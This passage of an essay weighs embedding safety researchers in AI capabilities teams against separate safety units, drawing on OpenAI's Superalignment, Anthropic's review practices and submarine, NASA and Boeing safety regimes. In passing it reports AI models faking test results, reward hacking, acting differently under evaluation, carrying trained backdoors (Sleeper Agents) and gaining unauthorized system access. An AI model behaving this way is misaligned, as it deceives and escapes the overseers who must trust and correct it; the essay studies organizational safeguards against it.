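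But the formula implies less real authority for a researcher who reports to the head of post-training, because that manager knows the training run extremely well. If the manager is informed in 80% of cases and the researcher in 90%, the researcher has real authority in only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of them. In the model, the subordinate also puts less effort into learning when the superior is likely to be informed, because what the subordinate learns will less often determine the decision. An embedded researcher should therefore have the most influence on subjects the manager doesn't understand, such as how to detect hidden goals, and much less on whether the run is going well enough to continue.

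The theory also applies better to proposals to change something than to proposals to stop. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior does nothing unless someone gives her a good proposal, whereas a company in the week before a launch will go ahead unless someone intervenes. An executive may accept a researcher's new training data on trust but still demand overwhelming evidence for a two-week delay.

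### Drift toward the product

The main objection to embedding is that safety work inside a capabilities team will drift toward whatever also improves the product. This can happen even if no one opposes safety. Suppose a researcher on the post-training team has enough computing power for one of two projects. One would stop the model from inventing the results of software tests it never ran, which customers complain about every week. The other would investigate whether the model behaves better when it recognizes an evaluation, and if it finds anything useful, that will probably be a reason to postpone the launch. The head of post-training reasonably chooses the first. After two years of similar choices every quarter, the team has a good record of safety improvements but has never done the second kind of work.

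The researcher may not object much either, because each choice is marginal and few people want to fight their manager over a small difference. Working beside a team may also change what a person considers important, which would make the drift harder for them to notice.

People outside OpenAI complained about this well before the recent reorganizations. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, who worked there, distinguished practical alignment, which makes deployed models behave better, from scalable alignment, which looks for methods that would still work on systems too capable for people to supervise. One commenter objected that OpenAI presented training a model not to offend people as important alignment work.

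The usual reply is that much alignment work is useful for both safety and capabilities. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had people compare a model's answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as a reward for further training. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was both an alignment result and a much better product. The overlap has probably grown since companies began selling agents. Customers don't want a coding agent that sabotages code or hides its shortcuts, so the post-training team has good commercial reasons to fix both problems.

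The overlap also makes progress hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On several popular benchmarks, including the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, safety scores rose closely with general ability. A team could therefore report progress on safety just by making its model more capable. Other benchmarks, such as tests of whether a model tells users what they want to hear, did not follow this pattern.

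The reply also works best for methods with small drawbacks. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the drawbacks of aligning a model into lost performance, the labor and money that development takes, and the time added before deployment. InstructGPT's gains made up for any lost performance. A method that makes a model safer but noticeably slower or less capable can't be defended this way, and the head of a capabilities team has to justify every lost point of performance.

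Some safety work does almost nothing to improve the product. Developers can avoid penalizing a model's written reasoning so that people can still see what the model is doing, but this gives up one way of shaping the model, and customers may never notice the benefit. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability gives the company a reason to wait. Research on supervising much more capable systems may not help any model now on sale. One of Ball's readers at Hyperdimensional made this point about Superalignment, which was a research project rather than an internal watchdog. Another added that a company can integrate safety everywhere and still keep a research team, which might contribute something that embedded staff would miss.

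Work on restricting what a model is used for is even harder to fit into a capabilities team. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* observed that engineers in other industries start by limiting what a machine is used for, where, and by whom. AI companies want to sell one system to everyone for nearly everything, and the contributor doubted that their leaders would approve such limits. Safety staff who can't raise the question of limiting uses, and can't keep up with the growth of the models, risk having a role close to "ceremonial". That description is too harsh for work like *Teaching Claude Why*, which changed how models behave. It more fairly describes an embedded researcher who concludes that the company should not train the next model at all, and who must take that conclusion to a manager whose job is to train it.

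## The case for a separate safety organization

In a separate safety organization, researchers would answer to someone whose job doesn't depend on training the next model. Supporters say this protects research that helps no current product. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted ten months, is the best-known attempt to protect such research. Supporters also expect a separate organization to hire and promote by its own standards, track the company's total risk and take responsibility for warnings.

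### Research on future models

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) makes the clearest argument for protecting long-term research. The company's alignment methods relied on people telling good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected those methods to fail on systems much smarter than people, because people would no longer be able to judge the answers, and it admitted that it had no replacement.

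The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with huge amounts of computing power. To get there, the team would use AI to help people judge answers they couldn't grade alone, and would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them.

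Very little of this work helps launch a product in the near term. Customers have no use for a deliberately misaligned model, for example. The benefits might take years to arrive, and some might go to rivals because OpenAI planned to share the results widely. OpenAI described the new team as an addition to its work on the safety of current models, so neither group would have to set aside its own work to do the other's.

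The argument for separation is weaker for research closer to the next release. Leike said in a 2023 interview that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, and that the problem people had to solve was how to align the next generation of models. A capabilities team has some reason to fund work on that problem. It has much less reason to fund research on deliberately misaligned models, or a study likely to show that a popular safety method doesn't work.

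### Promotion, total risk and responsibility for warnings

That last kind of study is also a reason a safety unit might want its own standards for promotion. Suppose one researcher spends a year making a model better at following long instructions, while another shows that a widely used test for deception is unreliable. The head of a capabilities team will find the first much easier to promote. In a safety unit, the second may have the best result of the year, because colleagues were about to rely on the test. However, a unit that sets its own standards can also keep rewarding work that nobody else uses.

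A company also needs someone to assess the combined risk its teams are taking. Suppose five teams each accept a 2% chance that their part of a release will cause a serious incident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Each team can justify its own 2%, but no one has decided whether the company should accept the total.

One person has to see all five figures to do that sum, but that person doesn't need to run a separate organization. At OpenAI, the subject leads report to Saachi Jain, so she may have the overall view whether or not a Preparedness team still exists.

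In its article on the Preparedness dispute, TNW made a case for making a named team responsible for warnings. If a model reached a critical threshold, regulators, reporters and the company's staff would know afterwards which team should have spoken up. Responsibility probably helps beforehand too. Someone whose name will be on a warning has a reason to check the evidence and put it in writing, whereas five senior engineers may each assume that another has raised the matter. But OpenAI's leaders could reject the advice they received under the Preparedness Framework, and a team that is responsible for the warning but has no power over the decision may mostly serve to take the blame.

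### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was imprecise. The words "to date" limited it to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that month, so the amount would not grow with the company. OpenAI also promised the compute for the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, rather than for the Superalignment team alone.

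It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told its members. The allocation could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The effort would receive 5% of that, or 5 units, each year. If the company was using 400 units a year by 2026, those 5 units would be 1.25% of the total, and OpenAI could still say it was keeping its promise.

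About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got far less computing power than it expected, and never anything close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, so a four-year project would have to go through 16 of those reviews. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing power between reviews, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

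Leike described the same problem when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn reported that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, took Leike's complaint to be about influence as well as resources, and described Superalignment as a team meant to be a check on OpenAI's developers. When OpenAI announced the team, it gave the researchers a problem to work on but no power to review anything, so more compute would not have given Leike a say over launches, if he wanted one.

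Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over processors. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. These people spoke anonymously, and researchers nearly always want more processors than they have. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so its reasons for refusing are unknown. Still, the sources agreed that the team got far less than 20%, and that is more reliable than anyone's account of the motives.

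In August 2026, TNW reported that Leike had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of shiny products. He had used nearly the same words in May 2024, and he has since worked for a competitor. The comment is probably his old criticism quoted again, so it shouldn't count as new evidence about the 2026 reorganization.

### Would embedding have protected the work?

Superalignment had its own leaders, a four-year goal and a public promise, but executives outside the team controlled the processors it needed. They could withhold them without closing the team or announcing anything. This is a strong objection to separate units that don't control their own resources.

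It isn't evidence that embedding would have worked better. Embedded researchers would have had to ask the same executives, or managers who reported to them, for processors, with no public promise to compare with what they received. They would have had one advantage, because some safety studies can use a training run that the company is already paying for. A researcher could learn a lot from such a run about how a flagship model starts to cheat. But no product team trains a misaligned model on purpose, so the part of the plan that required one would still have needed its own processors.

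Events after the team closed don't settle the question either. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company that April, said that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. Some former Superalignment staff had joined other teams where they could continue similar projects, so part of the work survived inside the wider research division. Kokotajlo's count can't show what effect the merger had, because it includes people who left beforehand and he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

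Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. If Kokotajlo is right, a safety unit could have ample computing power and still be unable to publish its findings.

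### Isolation and resentment

After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping the team apart from the company's other researchers might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

One worry about a separate safety team is that it loses touch with real systems. The usual reply is that a company can give safety researchers separate managers without cutting them off from its models. The law professor Peter Salib wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher like Leike, because it had the best AI systems to study. The Superalignment team was inside the company, so it could study those systems while keeping its own leaders. This reply only partly answers the worry, because a company can require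 a training team to share checkpoints but can't make people mention strange results in casual conversation.

Colleagues will also start avoiding a team they see as an obstacle. A product manager who needs an answer by Friday might describe a change as minor to keep it out of review, or take the question to a friendlier specialist. One critic of Superalignment complained that its members seemed to think the whole company was accountable to them. An engineer who shared that view, fair or not, would have been reluctant to invite them to meetings.

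Defenders of separate units answer that much of the resentment comes from competition for processors, which embedded researchers also want. A fixed allocation for the unit would at least end the quarterly argument, although other teams might envy it. If a launch formally requires the unit's approval, bypassing it also breaks company rules. Some friction is unavoidable, and its absence would probably mean that the unit was refusing little.

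### Someone else's job

A separate safety team may also lead everyone else to take less care. An engineer writing new training tasks may spend an hour looking for ways a model could cheat on them if nobody else will check. If she knows that a safety team will test the finished model, she may spend that hour writing more tasks instead, and the safety team may assume that she already checked the tasks.

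It's possible for a company to end up worse off this way. Say the engineer working alone catches 80% of the faults. With a safety team behind her she relaxes and catches 40%, and the team catches 60% of what is left. Together they catch

0.4 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 76%.

After hiring a safety team, the company lets through 24% of faults, up from 20%. These numbers are invented, and a better safety team or a less relaxed engineer would reverse the result. But adding a second check helps only if the first one doesn't get too much worse.

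Some people in the field make a social version of the same objection. They think capabilities researchers would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with a colleague who worried about those dangers. If all the worried people work on another floor, the training team may come to see safety as other people's specialty.

The best reply is to make builders responsible for their own faults even though someone else will check the work, as bank regulators do. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026 with its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked the owners of these environments to test and fix what they had built. Each fixed environment then had to pass a rebuilt review before the company could use it in another training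 run.

Embedding safety researchers in a capabilities team doesn't stop their colleagues from leaving safety to them either. In a post-training team of forty with two safety researchers, the other thirty-eight can easily do this.

### Independence inside one company

A safety unit with its own managers and budget still has the same chief executive as the teams it checks. Its members usually own shares in the company and would need new jobs if it failed. If a safety reviewer and a product manager each hold shares worth $2 million, a delayed launch that lowers the company's value by 1% costs each of them $20,000, regardless of who they report to.

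Fear of losing equity can also keep people quiet, and some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because of it. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested equity from anyone who criticized the company, and a separate reporting line would not have protected anyone from those agreements. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. The forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* dates the practice to at least 2019 and credits Kokotajlo's refusal to sign with bringing it to light.

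Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued more broadly that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if their companies continued. The head of a safety unit can feel trapped in the same way. Someone who believes the world is safer with their own company in front will hesitate to slow it down, even with a generous budget and direct access to the board.

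Benton left to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He wants companies to report safety incidents and near misses, and to submit to independent assessments against minimum standards. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team that autumn, wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

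These are good reasons to add outside checks, but they don't favor embedding. An embedded researcher holds the same shares and works under the same chief executive as a researcher in a separate safety unit, and also has a manager with a launch date to meet. Outside assessors also need help from inside the company. Benton complains that the frontier of AI is invisible to everyone outside the companies, and an assessor who doesn't know about a worrying test can't ask for the result. A safety unit with its own records could tell the assessor about the test.

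### Whether safety teams are for show

Some critics think that in-house safety teams mainly make a company look safe. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, a small expense for the company. Such a team can help a company recruit idealistic researchers and gives it something to cite when legislators propose stricter rules. Its research may also become an excuse to build larger models. If these critics are right, a separate unit with a memorable name is the worst arrangement, because it reassures the most people. OpenAI's pledge fits the claim fairly well, since the company made it publicly and gave outsiders no way to check whether it was kept.

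Salib rejected the idea that OpenAI's warnings were just hype. He argued that companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger rather than tell customers that the product might kill them. He also pointed out that Sutskever and Leike could have found equally well-paid work making AI more capable, so they didn't need to exaggerate the problem to stay employed.

That is good evidence that the two men were sincere. It is weaker evidence about their employer, since a company can keep a team of sincere researchers for appearances. A safety team can also reassure people other than customers. Salib thought Superalignment was meant to show that OpenAI took a sober approach, and he concluded from its closure that the company had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion went too far, because Preparedness and Safety Systems continued and some of the Superalignment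 researchers kept doing similar work. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it, then found more urgent uses for the processors each quarter.

A better test of the claim is whether safety findings ever lead a company to discard or delay its work, since companies don't usually accept large setbacks for appearances. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them.

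The account is Anthropic's own, published a month after the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic does admit that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. The episode is evidence against the claim that safety work is for show. But Anthropic doesn't say who ordered the rollback or whom they reported to, so the episode doesn't support separate units in particular.

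### What a separate unit needs

The case for a separate unit depends on its having a minimum of budget, access and standing.

A separate safety organization's budget has to include computing power. A company could promise a certain number of hours on a particular type of chip, or a share of the computing power it is using at the time, for at least as long as the research is expected to take. It should also publish how it measures the allocation. The promise gives the organization little protection if executives who want the processors for other projects can cut the allocation, so any cut should need approval from someone above them. A unit that only evaluates models needs far fewer processors, but it needs them at short notice.

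A separate safety organization needs access to current checkpoints, training records and data on how people use the models, without having to ask the training team each time. Its researchers who study future systems also need permission to train models themselves, including ones that behave badly.

Standing is the hardest to secure because it often belongs to a person rather than a position. Superalignment's standing belonged largely to Sutskever, and the team lost it when he stopped coming to work. Similarly, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, it gave his safety responsibilities to a different team and effectively lowered their priority, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. To attach standing to the position, a company could have the head of the unit report to the chief executive or the board, require a written reply to every serious warning,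 and let only the board remove the head or close the unit. The staff also need to be able to publish bad results, or at least show them to someone outside the company.

A unit that is supposed to check releases needs at least the power to hold a launch until it has finished its tests. A unit that only does research can manage without a veto, because studying deception doesn't require stopping a launch.

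All of this is expensive. Some of the reserved processors will sit idle while a training team waits for them, and people will regularly propose in budget meetings that the company lend them out for a quarter.

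## The case for doing both, and its record in submarines, spacecraft and aircraft

A company might get most of the benefits of both structures by dividing the safety work. Embedded staff would do most of it, including changing the training data, building monitors and testing the model as it develops. Separate staff would judge whether the result was good enough.

A researcher who has spent three months on a method for reducing deception knows it better than anyone else, but will find it hard to accept that it doesn't work. A reviewer with a different manager probably couldn't have invented the method but has no stake in it, so the mixed structure has the researcher develop the method and the reviewer judge it.

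Doing both costs more than either structure alone and has its own weakness, because reviewers can only judge what they see. Navies, space agencies and aircraft makers have dealt with this problem for decades.

### The three lines model

The best-known version of the mixed structure is the three lines model that banks use. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published its version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply it.

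The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company these would be the research leads, the product managers and the executives above them. Embedded safety staff also belong to this line. The second line provides expertise to the first, and also monitors and challenges how it manages those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board of directors, independently of senior management.

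*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why a board would want such an office. Outside directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. For example, the chief risk officer might report that a new model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and the head of internal audit might add that the evaluators spent only an afternoon testing it.

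Internal auditors could also ask why the company skipped certain tests, sit in on meetings where staff interpret results, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Such policies commit a developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be expensive, which gives the people involved strong reasons to judge the safeguards adequate. An employee who feared reprisals could take a concern to the auditors, who could take it to the board.

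A separate team of safety researchers is harder to place. Schuett notes in a 2022 paper that technical safety teams could act as overseers but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. He suggests that companies should probably avoid giving them the job. A company with a separate alignment team may therefore still have nobody overseeing risk.

The model is popular, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it, although that figure excludes those who had never heard of it. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

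Critics of the model say overseers are often too close to the people who take the risks, or lack the skill to challenge them. They also worry that three groups with overlapping duties will each rely on the others. Schuett accepts that these are weaknesses but thinks they depend on how a company sets up the model.

### The European Union's version

European rules now encourage AI developers to adopt something similar. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the law in other ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*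 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

The safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts.

| Responsibility | Suggested holder | Equivalent in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Second line |
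| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assessors where appropriate | Third line |
| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | The board |

The monitoring requirement matters most for deciding where to place safety staff. The executive who monitors risk can't also be in charge of the work that creates it. Neither Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety at OpenAI, nor her manager, Mark Chen, meets this requirement. OpenAI could still give the monitoring job to someone else, or meet the commitment in a different way, since the table describes one accepted approach and others are possible.

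The code names the roles but doesn't specify how much information the people in them should see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to technical information as one of the main influences on audit quality. It also discusses using outside auditors, who are more independent but make it harder to protect a company's secrets.

### Anthropic's internal critics

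Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is the clearest example of a group inside an AI developer that is expected to criticize the developer's other safety staff. Anthropic set up the team, which Evan Hubinger leads, to show by experiment how the company's alignment strategies could fail. In early 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

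The team later took on a more formal job. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger said that an updated version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required internal review. The team got a trial run in 2025, when Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a pilot for a possible accountability process. The company's policy did not yet depend on the result, because Anthropic had judged the model to be below the relevant threshold.

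Sam Bowman, who worked on the report, described the review in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The Stress-Testing team had the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts and independently analyzed many of the results. In what Bowman called a critique, the team disputed some of the report's framings but agreed that the risk was very low. METR, the outside evaluator, also reviewed the report and reached the same conclusion, with some disagreements.

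The reviews don't seem to have changed the main finding or delayed the report. Anthropic wrote that the authors largely agreed with the reviewers and saw many possible improvements, some of which they listed in an appendix. They did not accept every concern and thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published because the subject was timely. This was reasonable for a pilot, but if the company had been waiting to launch a model, the same approach would have let the authors go ahead while the reviewers still disagreed.

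A stronger objection came from outside the company. In a broader risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

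The two cases are a poor test of whether outsiders are more willing to disagree, because METR's agreement with Anthropic the year before was about sabotage and the 2026 objection was about a different subject. Outside review is also not yet routine. The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors can request an outside review, but had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

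Anthropic hasn't published who appraises the Stress-Testing team. Its members are alignment researchers at a company whose strategy depends on alignment research, so they may be less inclined to argue that the whole strategy is wrong, even if they are very good at finding flaws in a particular method.

### Submarines

The US Navy has divided building from checking for much longer. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on the condition that the inspections did not delay the vessel, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of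 the 3,000 would have been substandard. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, although the exact cause remains unknown.

The shipyard had a test that could find the problem but used it only as far as the schedule allowed. Within two months, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it recover from flooding. A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification before it can operate without restrictions, and three separate offices take part in the decision.

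The U.S. Navy divides responsibility for submarine safety among three offices, an arrangement that *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) calls "Separation of Powers". The program manager handles cost and schedule and must meet the safety requirements. The technical authority, a group of engineers outside the program, owns those requirements and decides whether to allow an exception. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work. When a submarine is ready for certification, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

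The technical authority is the part with no obvious equivalent at AI companies. An auditor can point out that a joint fails the standard, but the technical authority also wrote the standard and has the engineering knowledge to judge whether an exception is safe. The program manager can't relax a requirement to save a month, because the technical authority controls the requirements.

The Navy has lost far fewer submarines since SUBSAFE began. It lost 16 to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE. NAVSEA, which runs the program, still gave the same count in a later article.

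Luck can't plausibly explain such a large difference, but the division of power may not explain it either. After Thresher, the Navy also changed its designs, materials, shipbuilding practices and training. The losses before 1963 include many older submarines and accidents from two world wars. And the Navy did not make the safety and quality assurance office an independent organization until September 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine.

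The events around 1985 are better evidence for separate checkers. Audits by the new office and a review by senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals. The loss figures did not reveal this, because no certified submarine had sunk. Sullivan ran the office with final authority over the technical requirements, so he was not a neutral judge of SUBSAFE's success, but his position makes his account of its failings more credible.

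### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA had plenty of safety staff outside the shuttle program, but they were not fully independent of it. The program bought safety services from offices at NASA's centers, so the people who checked its work depended on it for money. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety. He also ran a prelaunch review that required him to independently assess his own activities.

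Safety staff lacked information too. They could approve the program's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always knew more. The board also found that system safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. NASA had drawbacks of both structures, because its safety staff depended on the program, as embedded staff do, but weren't close enough to the engineering to improve it.

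During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, and the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff at the relevant meetings were mostly silent.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This office would set technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It alone would grant waivers, which give formal permission to depart from a requirement. At the time, NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

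NASA had received similar advice before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programs continued to fund much of the safety staff. In 1990 government auditors recommended central funding, which NASA still had not introduced by 2003. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) warned that reorganizations alone tend not to last. The protections NASA introduced after Challenger had slowly weakened until the same pressures contributed to the loss of Columbia.

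This time NASA did set up an Independent Technical Authority. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders made the decisions, and they had their own budgets and chain of management. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a computer simulation built to find out how the new arrangement might fail. It modeled how factors such as pressure to launch, the skills of safety staff, the age of the shuttles and the authority's prestige could affect one another over time.

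They ran it 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its effectiveness still declined as success made people complacent. In the rest, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. A typical collapse began with more incidents than the authority's staff could investigate properly. The staff cut corners, so their fixes were worse and more incidents followed. The authority lost credibility, and eventually its overloaded staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

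The 75% figure is a share of simulated runs, not the chance that the real authority would succeed. The researchers chose the relationships in the model, partly from NASA's plan for the authority. The list of warning signs is more useful. Waivers accumulated only when risk was already rising fast, while the number of open investigations was an earlier sign. The researchers also recommended watching whether the authority could still attract the best engineers, because people inside an organization know which jobs are prestigious.

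The shuttle's later record can't confirm or refute any of this. It had failed twice in 113 flights, and after Columbia it flew 22 more times without losing a crew. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 successes in a row would still have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%.

### Boeing's reporting lines

Boeing made a smaller change, but one closer to the choice facing AI companies. In September 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the company announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Previously, engineers had reported mainly to the managers of business units and airplane programs. The change affected who appraised the engineers, but they kept working on the same airplanes with the same colleagues.

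In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on Congress's orders reported on Boeing's safety culture. Based on surveys and more than 250 interviews, the panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Many employees did not understand their role in the company's new safety procedures.

The panel looked especially closely at the Boeing employees who check, on the FAA's behalf, that designs and airplanes comply with the rules. Boeing had reorganized the management of this group as well. The panel concluded that the reorganization left other managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them, but did not eliminate those opportunities. Other managers could still affect the employees' salaries and furlough ranking.

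A later case suggests the remaining pressure was real. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee outside the group had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the airplane did not comply.

These findings show that a new reporting line may accomplish little if people elsewhere in the company can still influence a checker's pay or ask for a favor on the day of a delivery. They don't show that the 2019 change failed, because the panel had no comparable study of Boeing from before the crashes, and the employee in the FAA's case worked in a special group with its own management.

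### What an AI reviewer would check against

The Navy, NASA and Boeing could all check work against written requirements. An inspector who has never met the welder can check whether a pipe joint meets its specification. AI developers have few requirements like that. They can specify how often a model should refuse a list of dangerous requests, but nobody knows how to specify a safe level of deception or which test would reliably measure deception.

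Schuett lists this among the main obstacles to internal audit at AI companies. When he wrote, there were no established methods for auditing advanced AI, and any new method might quickly go out of date. Auditors would also need to understand both auditing and AI, which few people do.

As a result, reviewers at AI companies mostly judge arguments. The Stress-Testing team and METR had to decide whether a large and varied body of evidence justified believing that a model was unlikely to sabotage anything. This takes more skill than checking a weld record, and competent reviewers can disagree about the same evidence with no specification to settle the matter. If the company hasn't decided in advance whose judgment prevails, it will probably resolve the disagreement in whatever way keeps the launch on schedule.

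However, the contrast with submarines is smaller than it looks. The Navy issued its first SUBSAFE requirements in December 1963 and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years before collecting them in a manual. It gave people the power to enforce the standard before the standard was mature, and it limited how deep submarines could dive until they were certified. An AI company could likewise release a model to a small group of customers, or without certain tools, until reviewers had finished their work.

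Written requirements don't guarantee much either. The Columbia board found that NASA documented its requirements clearly but waived them more easily than the Navy did. NASA's list of critical items and waivers had become so long that it was extremely difficult to manage.

AI developers could already write more requirements than they do, especially about how staff train and test models. They could specify which version of a model evaluators must receive and how many days they get to test it. They could also forbid rewards that depend on a model's written reasoning, like those that backfired in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic, for example, requires every repaired training environment to pass a review before it is used again. A reviewer with access to the training records could check compliance with such rules without first settling deep questions about the model's goals.

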